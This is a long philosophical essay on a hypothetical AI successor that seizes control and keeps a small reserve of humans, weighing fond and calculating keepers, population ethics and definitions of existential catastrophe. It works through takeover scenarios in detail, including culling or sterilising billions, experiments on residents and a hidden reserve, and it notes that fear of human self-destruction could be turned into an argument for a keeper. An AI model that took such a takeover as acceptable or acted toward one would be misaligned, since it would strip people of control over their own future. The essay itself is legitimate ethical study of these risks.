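The fond keeper's residents have love without respect. Pettit thinks that respect requires legal limits as well as good will, and no law limits the fond keeper. Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* would be in the same position however devoted her husband was, because the law puts her in his power. The calculating keeper's residents have neither love nor respect. Love also doesn't require care that would put someone else's life at risk, so a fond keeper might sacrifice its residents to save a larger population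 elsewhere.

### The butcher and the baker

If it is bad to be useful to someone who doesn't love you, most people are already badly off. In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) observed that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of their regard for their own interest, not their benevolence. He noted that a person in a civilised society needs help from a great many people but can scarcely make a few friends in a lifetime.

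This objection is right that people can live well on one another's self-interest. But Adam Smith was describing a bargain, in which each side offers something the other wants. You can refuse the baker's price, buy from his rival or bake at home, so he has to offer terms you will accept. The residents agree no terms with their keeper, who decides how many children they have, and they can't withhold what they provide or go elsewhere.

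These differences also explain why we seldom need to ask about the baker's feelings. He may be as cold as Parfit's gangster, but we have some protection because we can walk out and he can't lawfully rob us. A small child can't leave her parents or bargain with them, so it matters far more whether they love her. The less people can refuse, the more they depend on the motives of whoever looks after them.

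Adam Smith's point about benevolence applies to the fond keeper too. He contrasted trade with a spaniel trying to catch its master's attention at dinner, and remarked that only a beggar chooses to depend chiefly on benevolence. The fond keeper's residents depend on the keeper's benevolence for everything. They might prefer to deal with an indifferent baker, if they had something to sell and could buy elsewhere.

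Real markets don't always offer those protections. Someone who needs a medicine that only one company makes can't buy it elsewhere, so she shares some of the residents' complaint even though she pays for the medicine.

### When use and affection mix

A keeper might value its residents both for themselves and for their use, and having both motives is not suspicious. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thought that the best kind of friends wish each other well for the other's sake and are also useful to each other.

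What matters is how much care the keeper's affection would support by itself. Suppose a resident's care takes 4 units of the keeper's resources a year, her usefulness is worth 5 units to it, and its fondness makes her welfare worth another 1. The keeper looks after her. If she stopped being useful, the fondness wouldn't justify the 4 units, and the keeper would give her less or nothing. If her care took only 0.5 units, the fondness would be enough to sustain it. The keeper could truthfully say in both cases that it was fond of her.

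Kant's objection also applies to someone who has some concern for the person he uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan, though he wouldn't lie if the loss were likely to bankrupt the lender. He cares about the lender to some extent, but Kant would still say that he uses the lender merely as a means. A keeper that spared its residents from painful experiments might likewise use them in every other way without asking.

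Motives can also change. Aristotle held that a friendship based on usefulness ends when the usefulness does, and that goodwill comes from seeing some excellence in a person, such as courage, rather than from such a friendship. But in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he allowed that lovers sometimes remain friends after youthful beauty has faded, if familiarity has taught them to love each other's characters. Similarly, an AI that first kept humans because they were useful might, after a few centuries with them, come to value them for other qualities.

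The keeper might also grow attached to the residents because of the work it had put into looking after them. Aristotle thought that people who help others tend to love them more than they are loved in return, much as poets love their own poems. This attachment would be good for the residents in some ways, but a keeper that loved people as its handiwork might also want to revise them, as poets revise their poems, and might not want them to become anything it hadn't planned.

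Dogs show that animals can go from workers to companions. People have long kept them to hunt, herd and guard, and many family dogs now do no work. Cattle have also worked for people for thousands of years, but most have not become companions. McInerney places pets near the top of the scale of human concern and farm animals lower down. Long service is evidently not enough to make an animal a companion. Dogs also lived close to people, who could probably extend to them the affection they already felt for one another.

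A keeper that felt no affection for anyone would feel none for humans. It might even treat any fondness that developed as a fault and correct it, since fondness would lead it to spend resources on people it no longer needed. A successor that started out with a slight regard for humans, or guarded its aims less carefully, would be more likely to grow fond of the people it kept. But affection wouldn't guarantee good treatment. People who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

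### If the use never ended

If the calculating keeper were certain always to need each resident, whatever their age, no resident would have any reason to fear abandonment. Certainty about needing a population is not enough, because the keeper could always need one without needing a particular woman of ninety.

This doesn't by itself remove the loss Pettit describes. A rich man may be certain never to lose his money, and it can still be true that his wife would leave him if he did. To remove it too, we have to suppose the residents would be useful in every situation that could arise. The calculating keeper's care would then be as dependable as the fond keeper's.

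Ferguson (2018) argues in *On Love's Robustness* that dependable care can still fall short of love. He imagines a skilled gold-digger who cares for a partner in order to inherit a fortune, and who would lose the disposition to care if the fortune disappeared. Pettit doesn't require love to survive the loss of the disposition behind it, so the gold-digger seems to meet his conditions for love. Pettit replies that the gold-digger would still be disposed to sponge off people even with nothing left to take. This reply is less helpful if the fortune could never disappear.

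Hurley makes a similar objection by imagining a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do you favours. The stranger might be more reliable than your friends, and you might be glad of the help, but you wouldn't have gained a friend. Ferguson holds that an act of care is loving only if the person does it for the right sort of reason.

Even if the residents could never stop being useful, part of the loss would remain, because the keeper wouldn't be looking after them for their own sake. Kant's complaint would remain too, because being permanently needed doesn't make people any more able to refuse their keeper. On some theories of welfare, the keeper's motive makes life worse for a woman who longs for its love. For her neighbour, who doesn't care what the keeper feels, it is at most a wrong that does him no harm. He might sensibly prefer a calculating keeper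 that let him leave to a fond one that locked him in.

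## How far this falls short of a good human future

Neither the fond keeper nor the calculating one gives people what they could have had if no successor had taken over and things had gone well. In that future, humans would be numerous and free, their lives would keep improving, and they would choose their own course. This is a demanding comparison, since many futures without a keeper would also fall short of it, and people might ruin their prospects through war or bad government. But a keeper that takes over while a good future is still possible removes that chance, so the comparison shows how much people stand to lose.

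### What people could have had

In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that humans have about a million years left if they last as long as a typical species. They could last far longer if they reached other stars, and our galaxy has 100 billion. Life could also be much better than it is. Anaesthetics have already removed a good deal of pain, and people's best moments are so much better than their ordinary days that ordinary days could improve a lot.

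Ord also cares about humans' ability to determine their own future. Chimpanzees lack this control, although they are clever, because what happens to them depends on what humans decide. Once humanity is safe from destroying itself, Ord would like it to take its time, perhaps centuries, over questions such as whether people should alter their bodies and how they should govern many planets. Residents of a reserve could discuss the same questions, but their conclusions would have no effect outside it.

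In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a more concrete picture called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing, and people settle disputes by bargaining instead of war. A reserve of 40,000 people might match the happiness and the peace.

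People in a good future would probably live alongside superintelligent machines that served them, which causes its own problem. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, writes that Bostrom thinks people could cope with losing their jobs if their culture taught them to enjoy art, sport and conversation. It would be harder to cope if the things they did for themselves became pointless too. For example, tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and an AI could edit a new skill into your brain without any study. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds Bostrom's example of parents who know that an AI nanny would bring up their child better than they could.

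People under a keeper wouldn't necessarily be more useless than people in a good future. They might even be less so, since residents kept as a backup have a job that somebody needs done. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life involves producing something of value. People in the solved world couldn't do this if machines did everything better, though Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. On Metz's theory, a woman who maintains the keeper's power lines could have a kind of meaning that people in the solved world lack, provided that what she keeps running is valuable.

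But people in the solved world could address their problem by banning the robots, bringing up their own children anyway, or asking an AI to design difficult projects for them, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". The keeper gave the woman who maintains the power lines her purpose, and she can't exchange it for another.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates how many people could live in the future if humans never left Earth. He assumes the planet will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of 100 years each.

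A reserve of 40,000 people that lasted just as long would have 400 billion lives, or 0.004% of Bostrom's figure. To match the value of the free future, each life in the reserve would have to be 25,000 times as good as a life in that future. Longer lives wouldn't help, because if residents lived for 400 years, only a quarter as many people could live there over the same period.

The result depends heavily on how many people the keeper preserves and whether free people would have settled space. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or at least 10^54 years if most minds ran on computers.

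| People kept for a billion years | Years of life | Compared with a billion free people on Earth | Compared with biological humans across space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4 × 10^13 | 0.004% | 4 × 10^−21 |
| 10 million | 10^16 | 1% | 10^−18 |
| 8 billion | 8 × 10^18 | 800% | 8 × 10^−16 |

An AI that let all eight billion people remain on Earth would preserve more life than Bostrom's Earth-only future contains, but less than a millionth of a billionth of the life there could have been if people had spread through space.

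These comparisons assume that the free future lasts. If a free population of a billion died out after a million years, as a typical species might, its members would have lived 10^15 years in total. A keeper that protected a population of ten million for a billion years would allow ten times as many years of life. Someone who thinks humans are likely to destroy themselves could use this as an argument for a keeper. But the keeper would have to find people useful for a billion years, and a free humanity that died out after a million years would not have had the good future Ord has in mind.

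### Do the missing people count?

Nearly all of this loss consists of people who will never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is bad. On the *total view*, one population is better than another if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater, so every missing happy person is a loss. On the *average view*, only average welfare matters, so there would be no loss if life in the reserve were as good as life in the free future. But the average view also has the strange implication that if everyone were in agony, adding more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement, because it would raise the average.

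A *critical-level view* adds up only the welfare above some positive level and subtracts any shortfall below it, so people whose lives are barely worth living make the world worse. A *variable-value view* combines total and average welfare, so extra people matter a lot when the population is small and hardly at all when it is large.

Suppose a life in the reserve is worth 6 and a life in the free future is worth 8, on a scale where a life at 0 is no better or worse than not existing. The reserve has 4 × 10^11 lives and the free future has 10^16. For the variable-value view, suppose the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by *N*/(*N* + 10^12), where *N* is the number of lives, so extra people add very little once there have been many trillions.

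| Theory | Reserve | Free future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^16 | Reserve has 0.003% of the value |
| Average | 6 | 8 | Reserve has 75% of the value |
| Critical level of 5 | 4 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^16 | Reserve has about 0.001% of the value |
| Critical level of 7 | −4 × 10^11 | 10^16 | Reserve has negative value |
| Critical level of 9 | −1.2 × 10^12 | −10^16 | Both are negative, and the reserve is better |
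| Variable value | 1.7 | 8.0 | Reserve has about 21% of the value |

The critical-level view gives three quite different answers, depending on where the level is. With the level at 9, the free future is worse because it contains far more people whose lives fall below that level. Few people would set the level so high that adding good lives made the world worse, but the theory doesn't determine where to set it.

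*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A person who never exists isn't worse off, and neither is someone born in the reserve 500 years after the takeover, if her life is worth living. She wouldn't have existed in the free future, because different people would have met and had different children. On these views, the loss therefore depends mainly on what happens to people who are alive when the successor takes over, so it depends heavily on how the keeper reduces the population from eight billion to 40,000. The loss is vast if the keeper kills most of them, but it may be small if the keeper limits couples to one child and lets everyone live out a normal life.

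The shortfall may still be larger than it looks. Bostrom points out that even on a person-affecting view, people alive today could gain enormously from mature technology, because it might let them live for as long as their resources lasted. Suppose that each of the eight billion people alive today would have lived another 1,000 years in the good future but lives only another 40 under the keeper. Together they lose about 7.7 trillion years of life, even though the keeper kills nobody.

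On all these theories, killing people who had good years ahead of them counts against the keeper. This is true even on the average view, since their lives go less well than they would have. The misery of experimental subjects also counts against the keeper, at least on those person-affecting views that allow a life to be worse for someone than no life. But the conclusion that a reserve loses 99.996% of what matters depends on assuming that people who will never exist count as much as people who do.

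### A future with one thing missing

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a future that everyone in it likes could miss most of the possible value. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1. A very low score for one factor then makes the whole product low. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is only 0.03, so the product is about 0.02.

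Suppose a reserve scores 0.9 each for happiness, health and friendship, but 0.1 for control over its own future. If the factors multiply, their product is about 0.07, so the reserve misses 93% of what it could have had. If they add up instead, their average is 0.7, so it misses only 30%.

People disagree about the value of kept lives partly because they disagree about how to combine the things that make a life good. Multiplying them seems too harsh for an individual, since it could imply that a healthy woman with good friends has lost nine-tenths of the value of her life because she has no say in what happens outside the place where she is kept. Multiplication is more plausible for a whole civilisation, where one bad decision can affect everything else. If a keeper decides that nobody may study medicine, for example, health and happiness will eventually suffer too.

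*Better Futures* also warns that people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible. How residents feel is therefore an unreliable way to judge a reserve. MacAskill and Moorhouse are thinking of people who do this to themselves, but the keeper of the conditioned reserve does it to others. Because nobody complains in either case, people don't have much reason to look for anything better.

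*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the scores in this model can't fall below zero, although futures with negative value are easy to imagine. This matters for a keeper that runs experiments. If 40,000 people have lives worth 6 each and a million experimental subjects have lives worth −6 each, the total is well below zero, which a score between 0 and 1 can't represent.

Comparing a reserve with the best possible future can also hide how much worse the reserve is than a good future. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because there are about 20 billion galaxies we could affect. By that standard, common-sense utopia and the reserve both score close to zero, even though common-sense utopia has 2.5 million times as many people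 and they run their own affairs.

### What a headcount leaves out

Suppose a keeper preserved all eight billion people for a billion years and made them as happy as they would have been without it. If people would never have left Earth, little would be wrong with this under any of the theories of population above. But people would still have lost the power to direct their own future, and perhaps the chance to keep changing.

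People can lose the freedom to act together as well as their individual freedom. Free people could decide to settle Mars, return Africa to wildlife or stop building machines. Some of these decisions would be foolish, and a superintelligence might make better ones, but people could take its advice and still decide for themselves. Under a keeper, they could hold a referendum on settling Mars, but the keeper would decide whether to act on the result.

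Progress matters partly because nobody knows yet what the best future would be like. Bostrom argues that this gives us a strong reason to protect and improve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. People find it hard to see the moral mistakes of their own society. As MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, and often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that these were wrong. A keeper that froze human culture in 2026 to study it would preserve whatever moral mistakes people are making now, just as freezing it in 1700 would have preserved the slave trade.

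A keeper that wanted a faithful sample of early humans would also have a reason to stop people from changing their own biology. Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing humans from transforming their biology could itself be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Someone who likes human nature as it is may not see this as much of a loss, but she might still want her descendants to be able to cure a hereditary disease or double their memory if they chose to.

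Kept people would also have no say in how space is settled. MacAskill expects the first period of settlement to determine who controls nearly all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever reach. Ord regards humans as stewards who can work out what is best for other species as well as for themselves, and who might one day save life on Earth from the brightening Sun. A successor could do that too if it cared about other species, but if it didn't, the kept people would be unable to do it themselves.

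The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, offers a way to think about such losses without adding up anyone's welfare. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects. It includes making society more just, understanding the world, continuing artistic traditions and hoping that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. How the later stages grow out of the earlier ones is part of what matters. He thinks we owe this project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

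People in a reserve could continue some of these projects. They could still write songs and bring up children, and in a backup reserve they might do serious science. But no one in a reserve could make the wider world more just, and in the hidden reserve even the historians would be adding to a history the keeper had forged. How much this matters to someone depends on whether she sees herself as part of a project. A farmer who wants only a good harvest and healthy children may lose very little that he cares about.

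### Is a reserve an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. All four depend on *technological maturity*, which means close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity but can never achieve more than a small part of the value that was possible. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

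A reserve looks like permanent stagnation. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks new technology and stays in power through surveillance and mind-altering chemicals, which is close to how a keeper might run the conditioned reserve. A reserve is even closer to the "crunches" in Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002), a class of outcomes in which human life continues but people can never develop into something greater.

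However, by "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth. He has a good reason for this, since it needn't be a disaster if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us. But an AI successor is also intelligent and originated on Earth, and it could reach technological maturity while its 40,000 humans were still growing wheat. On this definition humanity wouldn't have stagnated, and the outcome would be judged by how the successor used its technology.

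If the successor had no experiences, the result would be what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. His example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. In this case, the only exception would be the people in the reserve. If the successor consisted of trillions of conscious beings with wonderful lives, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe.

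In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) thinks Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is flawed. Torres imagines that someone copies a religious extremist's mind onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and its descendants become superintelligent, destroy humanity and live happily ever after across the cosmos. Everybody on Earth has died by violence, but this does not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition because Earth-originating intelligent life has achieved its potential. Torres suggests defining existential catastrophe by what happens to the present population or to any future population that we care about.

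Torres's suggestion makes the answer depend on whom "we" care about, which may be unavoidable. Someone who asks what humans lose should class the reserve as permanent stagnation, since humans survive in it but will never reach maturity. But judging how well things go for everybody means counting the successors too, and the reserve is then only a small part of the answer.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes the second approach and makes it more precise. Greaves accepts that if another kind of being replaced humans, it need not be a catastrophe, as long as the newcomers were intelligent and could feel. Greaves then suggests measuring the loss in *expected value*, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before some event, *E*₁ its expected value given the event, and *E*₀ its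 expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*₁ > α(*E* − *E*₀),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 50% or 90% would be reasonable.

Suppose *E* is 100, *E*₀ is zero, and successors with good lives would be worth 80. The reserve adds almost nothing on the total view. If there is a 10% chance that the successors will have good lives, *E*₁ is about 8, and the takeover loses about 92% of the expected value, which is a catastrophe by both the 50% and 90% standards. If the chance is 60%, the loss is about 52%, which is a catastrophe only by the 50% standard. If the successors are certain to have good lives, the loss is only about 20%.

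A takeover would still be a catastrophe if it left a small chance of release. Greaves considers a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. Most of the expected value of humanity's future would be gone, because people probably wouldn't escape. Defining humanity's potential as the best future still possible would miss this loss, since they might escape. The same applies to a keeper with a 1% chance of freeing its residents. An undecided keeper with a 60% chance of handing the Earth back undamaged would be different, because the takeover would lose only about 40% of the expected value. Any catastrophe would come later, when the keeper decided to keep the Earth.

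People might not know that the catastrophe had happened. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping it will end. On the account Greaves favours, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people learn the truth. If people in the hidden reserve discovered their keeper after 3,000 years, the catastrophe would have happened long before.

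*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) has a category for civilisations that survive but are locked into a terrible form with little or no value. The underground experiments would belong in that category. A comfortable reserve fits it badly, because life there may not be terrible for anyone, but people can't get out of the reserve, just as they can't get out of Ord's dystopias.

### Would a modest life be enough?

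Someone might reply that this asks too much of the future. Most people who have ever lived had no hope of settling other galaxies, and their lives were no worse for it. If 40,000 people live in peace and comfort for a billion years while admirable successors explore the universe, it may seem greedy to complain about the missing 99.996%.

A tiny share of an enormous amount can still be a great deal. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one may sound barren but needn't be. Our own world, with all its suffering removed, might be worth no more than that. By the same reasoning, 0.004% is a share of the total and doesn't measure how well any resident lives from day to day.

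The huge totals also lead to choices that seem wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, the gamble is worth far more. Many people would think it mad to prefer the gamble. One way to avoid this result is to say that value has an upper limit, so that a good enough future is already close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse find most versions of this idea implausible or still very demanding. In one version, where the good and the bad in a future don't cancel out, a tiny proportion of bad things is enough to spoil a vast civilisation. But a small reserve does relatively well under that version, because it has far less room for bad things.

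The philosopher James Lenman goes further and argues, according to Bostrom, that it largely doesn't matter when humankind ends, provided it isn't too soon. If millions of extra years don't matter much, the same may be true of billions of extra people.

Successors might also carry on what people value most. Parents don't usually think their lives have failed when their children achieve more than they did. If successors discover the laws of physics, write great music and treat one another well, humans could take some pride in having made them, and live quietly alongside them without needing to govern the galaxy.

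This view is reasonable, and the numbers don't refute it, because it rejects the assumption that missing people are a loss. But it supports a modest life that people can accept or refuse, and a keeper's reserve doesn't give them that choice. A family that keeps a small farm because it likes farming lives differently from one whose landlord forbids it to do anything else, even if both farms produce the same crops. In a good future, people could still choose a quiet life, and others could choose to go to Mars.

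The successors would also have to be worthy, and there is some doubt that they would be if they preserved people only because people were useful. They might have rich and happy lives among themselves and still treat humans as people treat hens. Human civilisation has produced both cathedrals and battery farms, and a successor civilisation could likewise be admirable in one respect and appalling in another. People who took pride in its achievements would have to overlook how it treated their descendants.

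Even those who think a modest human life is enough could therefore ask for more than a reserve without taking much from the successors. If humans had the Milky Way and the successors had the other galaxies, the successors would still have more than 99.99999999% of all galaxies. People could then live as quietly as they liked. A successor that cared about humans even slightly might agree to this, but one that wanted them only as a backup would have no reason to.

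## Whether being kept would be better than extinction

A successor that had already taken over might choose only between keeping some people in a reserve and keeping nobody, and never consider giving people the Milky Way. The reserve then looks easy to defend. Life there would be worth living, it is better if more such lives exist, and the survivors' descendants might win back what humanity lost. On this argument, survival on any terms is better than extinction.

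A fair comparison has to assume the same fate for everyone outside the reserve. If the successor kills or sterilises the same billions in both cases, the reserve differs from extinction only in the 40,000 people kept there and the people born there later.

### When a life is worth living

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines a life worth living as one in which the goods outweigh the evils, so that it is good overall for the person who lives it. What counts as a good depends on the theory of welfare, but a life can lack a great deal and still be worth living.

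The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case, retold in the blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), that shows how low this bar is. A couple who want a $50,000 yacht agree to have a child and give him to a man as a slave. The master is fairly enlightened, and when the boy grows up, he insists that his life is worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born. He may well be right, although the couple and the master have done something terrible. A keeper that lets people be born because it has a use for them does much the same as the couple and the master together.

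By this standard, most people in a comfortable reserve would have lives worth living, but the experimental subjects might not. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it would be wrong even if it made nobody else worse off. A keeper that studied pain might create many people like Zeke.

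Other subjects would be harder to classify. Suppose a woman lives comfortably for eleven months of the year and is experimented on during the twelfth. If each comfortable month is worth 1 to her and the month of experiments is worth −5, her year comes to 6. If the month of experiments is worth −20 instead, her year comes to −9, even though she is comfortable for most of it.

Researchers call the worst possible futures *s-risks*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale. These futures are worse than extinction because they add enormous suffering as well as removing everything valuable, and because they could affect all sentient life, not just humans. A table in *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* uses an AI that keeps humans as "pets" as its example of an existential risk that involves neither extinction nor immense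 suffering.

The reserve of 40,000 belongs there too. Even a million people in agony underground would be too few for an s-risk, but they could still make the outcome worse than extinction, which contains no agony. The number of people suffering could also grow, since a keeper that experimented on scanned people could copy them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* lists the exploitation of future minds as one way vast suffering could arise, though it describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

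### Whether more good lives are better

For someone alive at the takeover, fifty pleasant years in the reserve are clearly better than dying immediately. But after a century or so, nearly everyone in the reserve would be someone who would never have existed without it. It is much less clear that their existence is a reason to prefer the reserve to extinction.

Many people think we have a strong reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but no reason to have a child just because she would be happy. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*, and Frick (2014) defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. If the asymmetry is correct, miserable people born in the reserve count against the reserve, but happy people born there don't count in its favour.

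The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who regards human extinction as the worst outcome that could practically happen, rejects the asymmetry. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) sets out his reasoning using Jonathan Glover's case of an infertility pill. If everyone takes the pill, each living person's welfare rises from 8 to 10, but no one else is ever born. McMahan thinks this would be worse than if no one took it. Since the pill benefits everyone alive, he reasons, the outcome must be worse because of the people who would have had good lives and now won't exist. He also argues that if a child's misery counts against creating him, another child's happiness should count in favour of creating her, because both have a great deal at stake.

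Roberts agrees that both children matter, but on her view a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts against having that child, but the happiness the other child would have had doesn't count against leaving that child unborn.

Parfit (2017) proposes in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that we compare outcomes by how much they benefit people, even if the worse outcome is worse for nobody. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) develop this idea in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, arguing that existing can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. On their view, we have a reason to create someone who would be glad to be alive, just as we have a reason not to create someone who would regret it.

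The dispute is unsettled. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, note that the asymmetry is popular but surprisingly hard to justify. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4.

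The asymmetry also implies that extinction would be better than the reserve even if very few residents had lives not worth living. Suppose one resident in 1,000 had such a life, because of illness or bad luck. Over a billion years, that would be 400 million of the reserve's 400 billion residents. Their lives would count against the reserve, and the good lives of the others would count for nothing. By the same reasoning, extinction would be better than almost any free future, since some free people would have such lives too. A defender of the asymmetry could avoid this implication by letting good lives cancel out bad ones without making an outcome good by themselves.

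The table compares extinction with three reserves, where a good life is worth 6 and a miserable one −6. It counts only people born after the takeover.

| View of future lives | 40,000 good lives | Plus 100 miserable lives | Plus a million miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every good life is a gain | Reserve better | Reserve better | Extinction better |
| Good lives only cancel bad ones | Neither better | Neither better | Extinction better |
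| Good lives count for nothing | Neither better | Extinction better | Extinction better |
| Critical level of 7 | Extinction better | Extinction better | Extinction better |

Roberts is neutral about creating happy people only if no available alternative would be even better for those same people. Creating people in even a comfortable reserve might therefore make things worse if the keeper could easily have given them better lives, although they are all glad to be alive. This is a good criticism of the keeper, which had the better alternative, but it is less useful to people whose only options are the reserve or extinction.

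### Peace, 99% and 100%

Parfit believed it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, because of what they could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. But kept people could achieve very little of this unless they got free.

His best-known argument about extinction depends on recovery in the same way. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still be ahead of them.

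Today, 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. A reserve of 40,000 is much smaller, but if its population grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight billion in about 1,200 years, which is almost no time on Parfit's scale. The main problem is that the keeper prevents this growth. Bostrom says we should expect a collapsed civilisation to be rebuilt eventually unless something in particular prevents it, and a keeper that limits births and bans research would do so. He considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction.

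So a remnant that can never recover is close to Parfit's third outcome, even though people are still alive. On the total view, if a free future on Earth is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the permanent reserve is worth about 0.003. A 1% chance of recovery would add about 1, making the reserve more than 300 times as valuable. On this view, almost all of the reserve's advantage over extinction comes from the chance of recovery.

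Ordinary people also seem to care about what survivors can look forward to. Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British people a version of Parfit's question in which the catastrophe killed 80% instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes as Parfit did, only 23% thought the greater difference was between 80% and 100%. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they said that survivors would eventually build a long and wonderful future. It was 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which suggests that the deaths had distracted many people from the loss of the future. A repeat in the United States found 19% for the basic question and 67% for the wonderful future, but no clear effect of sterilisation. None of these versions included survivors who could never recover.

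Someone who rejects the total view may still think that the reserve is much better than extinction, because 40,000 people survive who would otherwise have died. But Parfit's argument doesn't support that judgment, because it only explains why a remnant matters when it can become something more.

### How people might get out

People kept as a reserve might recover if their keeper failed. They would have the skills to survive, since a backup is kept for that situation, but they would also have to choose not to switch the keeper back on. People in a show village, who had learned only to look content, would have a much poorer chance.

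The failure would also have to spare the people and leave no other AI to take charge of them. That is most plausible soon after the takeover. Once a successor had spread to other stars, a disaster on Earth would destroy only part of it, and the rest could return and take charge of the reserve again.

A keeper might instead change its mind. It might grow fond of people, or conclude that it will never need them and let them go. But a keeper that no longer needed people could also clear the reserve. Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* that the residents get free and a chance *d* that the keeper disposes of them, and that neither chance changes. The probability that they get free first is about

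*r*/(*r* + *d*).

If *r* is 1 in 10,000 and *d* is 1 in 1,000, they have about a 9% chance of recovery. Making both events ten times rarer would make the reserve last longer without changing that chance. The keeper might also turn to experiments on a vast scale. If that future were as likely as a free one, and as bad as a free one would be good, it would cancel out the value of possible recovery.

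Species that survive only in human care have a mixed record. *Extinct in the wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) is the first thorough study of such animals and plants. According to Mongabay's *Last chance study highlights perilous state of extinct in the wild species* (2023), 95 species have had this status since 1950. Of these, 12 have returned to the wild, 11 have died out and 72 still survive only in human care. The Catarina pupfish, from Mexico, disappeared from the wild in 1994 and died out in captivity twenty years later because its keepers coordinated badly.

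The California condor is one of the successes of captive breeding. When only 22 birds remained, conservationists decided to capture them all. *Captive for Life* (Braverman, 2014) describes the dispute that followed. Opponents said "Better dead than bred!", and one ornithologist wanted the birds to fly for as long as they could and then die with dignity. The National Audubon Society sued to stop the capture, won at first and lost on appeal. By the end of 2025, there were 607 condors, 392 of them in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026).

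The people who wanted to let the condors die out were wrong about their prospects, but the wild birds still depend on their keepers. In 2025, 16 chicks left the nest in the wild and 22 wild birds died, so the wild population would have shrunk if the programme hadn't released another 46 birds. Lead poisoning has caused half of the deaths with a known cause since releases began, so the birds are returning to a place that is still dangerous. People who left a reserve while the AI that kept them still ran the planet would be in a similar position.

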